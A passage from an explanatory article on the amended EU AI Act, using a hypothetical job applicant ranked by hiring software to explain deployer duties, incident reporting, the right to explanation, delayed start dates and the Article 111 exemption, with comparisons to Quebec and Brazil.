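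The act does not prescribe which error rates the company should calculate, for which groups or how often. The Commission was supposed to settle some of these questions by February 2026 in a binding template for monitoring plans. The amending law replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to let providers adapt monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility is reasonable, since a form that suits hiring software may not suit a medical device. But the change removes a way to require every provider of hiring software to compare error rates between groups. Companies will have only three months between the deadline for the guidance and the start of the rules for Annex III systems.

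The AI Act now allows more organisations to use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Its exception to the data protection rules on such data originally covered only providers of high-risk systems, but the new Article 4a extends it to deployers and to other AI systems. The use must be strictly necessary, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) lists further conditions: artificial or anonymised data would not be enough, the data must be secure, and the organisation must delete them once it has corrected the bias. The extension does not require organisations to check for bias, and those that want to may lack the data. An employer, for example, often doesn't know its applicants' ethnic origin.

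### What the supermarket chain must do

Under Article 26, the chain must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the program, monitor how the program works and keep the logs under the chain's control for at least six months. If the chain has reason to believe the program endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the program and tell the provider and the authority.

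The chain must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. A non-binding introductory passage of the act adds that this notice should mention their right to an explanation. Without the notice, Marta might think a person read her application, and she is then unlikely to ask how a program ranked her.

### When a failure counts as a serious incident

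Article 73 requires providers to report *serious incidents*. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the full amended text, defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Unlawful discrimination against job applicants would count as such a breach.

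The company must report an incident as soon as it has established that its system caused it, or probably did, and no later than 15 days after the company or the deployer becomes aware of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a breach that harms people across several countries. The first report may be incomplete. The company must then investigate and correct the fault, but until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause.

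If the chain discovers the incident, it informs the company first. If it can't reach the company, it has to report the incident itself. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*, the company counts as unreachable if it does not answer within 24 hours.

The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority also informs the public bodies that protect them, such as an equality body. These bodies can obtain documents about the system through the authority, so they could read a monitoring plan that Marta cannot. Article 73 does not require anyone to inform the applicants affected by the fault.

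Companies complain that they cannot tell what they would have to report. DLA Piper (2025) notes that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are vague or undefined. The Commission was due to issue guidance by August 2025 and published a draft with a reporting form that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). It had still not published the final version in summer 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

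### What Marta can ask for

Article 86 lets a person ask a deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right does not extend to people affected by Annex I products, so a patient whose sepsis a model failed to detect could not use it unless the model was also listed in Annex III.

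The right to an explanation under Article 86 still applies when a human recruiter is involved, which makes it broader than the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it sets no deadline for an answer.

How much Marta learns depends on the chain's reply. If it writes, "Our software compared your experience with the requirements of the job, and we invited the highest-ranked applicants," she will learn that a program ranked her, but not what mistake it made. If it writes that six years without work lowered her rank, she will see the mistake at once. The chain may not know why she was ranked low, because only the software company can see how the program interprets a CV. The software company therefore has to build usable explanations into the product before anyone asks for them.

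Even the better letter would not get Marta an interview, because Article 86 gives her no right to correct the data, have a person review the decision or have it reversed. She could still ask the chain to reconsider. If no human took a meaningful part in rejecting her, she could also use the GDPR's right to contest the decision. She might have a claim under discrimination law as well.

Marta could complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to believe that someone has broken the act can complain, and the authority must take the complaint into account. But its task is to decide whether the chain and the company obeyed the act, so it could order changes to the program without anyone reconsidering her application.

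### Which of these duties already apply

Sources give different start dates for Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. *Article 73*, a page on the online guide artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2026 for incident reporting. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists both duties as in force since that day for AI in regulated products. But the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the rules on Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for those on AI in products. It lists general-purpose models, banned practices, transparency and AI literacy as the areas covered by enforcement since August 2026.

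The disagreement comes from the amended text. Under Article 113, the act has applied since 2 August 2026, with listed exceptions. The postponement covers only the first three sections of Chapter III, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the technical requirements and Article 26. Articles 72, 73, 85 and 86 are in Chapter IX, which the amending law did not postpone, so formally they already apply.

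For a hiring system, however, Articles 72, 73 and 86 have no practical effect yet:

1. They concern only high-risk systems, and the article that makes a hiring system high-risk does not apply until 2 December 2027.
2. Under Article 111, the act will cover a high-risk system that was already on the market by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Any hiring system on sale today is in this position.

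The same reasoning applies to AI in products until 2 August 2028. On this reading, Marta has no right to an explanation under Article 86 today, though a court could interpret the text differently.

Article 85 already has practical effect because it covers any breach of the act. For example, the act bans using AI to detect employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee whose employer breaks this ban can complain now if her country has an authority to receive the complaint. Member states had to appoint one by August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum found in summer 2026 that several had not done so for certain AI systems.

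The exemption in Article 111 could outlast the delay by many years. If the software company sells its program to one customer before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to others afterwards without meeting the new requirements. The exemption covers deployers too, so the chain would not have to explain its decisions under Article 86. Two people rejected by similar programs in 2029 could have different rights because one program went on sale a month earlier. The company would also have a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that made the program fairer. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

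### Why unequal treatment may go unreported

The deadlines in Article 73 start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident. A death is hard to overlook, but people may never notice the program's mistake about part-time work.

Suppose 200 of the chain's 300 applicants have always worked full-time and 100 have worked part-time for some years. The chain interviews 38 of the full-time group (19%) and 12 of the part-time group (12%). The gap is 7 percentage points, but with so few applicants the 95% margin of error is about 8 points, so the gap could be due to chance. Even a careful employer might see no incident to report.

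If 20 employers had similar results and sent them to the software company, the margin would shrink to about 2 points and the gap would be clear. But someone would still have to think of comparing these two groups, which Amsterdam failed to do with parents and other applicants.

The company also depends on employers for the data. If the program runs on the company's servers, the company can see how applicants rank, but only the employers know whom they interviewed, whom they hired and who did the job well. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide. Employers have to monitor the program and, where relevant, inform the company, but they don't have to send in every hiring result. NIST's study found that deployers often have reasons not to share more.

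Even a clear gap may not lead to a report. More women than men have worked part-time, so the program's mistake puts women at a disadvantage. Whether this is unlawful depends partly on the employer's justification for its selection method. Before reporting to the authority, the software company would therefore have to conclude that its own product had probably led to a breach of discrimination law. A simpler rule could require a report whenever the gap between two groups exceeds a fixed size. It would produce some false alarms, but the company wouldn't have to decide whether the law had probably been broken.

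### Was the delay justified?

The case for delay is mainly about technical standards. The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, for example, but does not give a figure. Standards are meant to turn such requirements into tests, and a company that follows an official standard can presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The standards were late, as were many national authorities, and the European Union gives both as reasons for the delay, along with higher costs than expected. Without standards, a small software company could pay for one set of tests in 2026 and learn a year later that it needed another.

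The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or by a final deadline at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead, as Cuatrecasas explains. Fixed dates help companies and applicants plan, but the standards could be late again.

Civil society groups want the act enforced in full and were urging EU leaders to support this in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The delay leaves people in Marta's position without the new protections for another 16 months. During that time, providers can put systems on the market that may then stay exempt permanently.

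Missing standards are a good reason to postpone tests of accuracy or data quality, but not the notice to applicants, because an employer does not need a technical standard to tell someone that software ranked her application. The EU could have postponed only the technical requirements and kept the original date for this notice and for explanations.

### Reasons and review in Quebec and Brazil

Unlike Article 86, two older privacy laws let people seek review of a decision. In Quebec, since September 2023, a person subject to a fully automated decision can ask a company which personal information it used and what the main reasons and factors were. She can have the information corrected, and the company must let her put her case to an employee who can review the decision. Brazil's data protection law gives people a right to have fully automated decisions reviewed, but the reviewer need not be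 human. Quebec's law would suit Marta best, because she could explain her part-time years to someone with the power to invite her to an interview. But neither right applies if a recruiter takes a real part in the decision, whereas Article 86 would still entitle her to an explanation.
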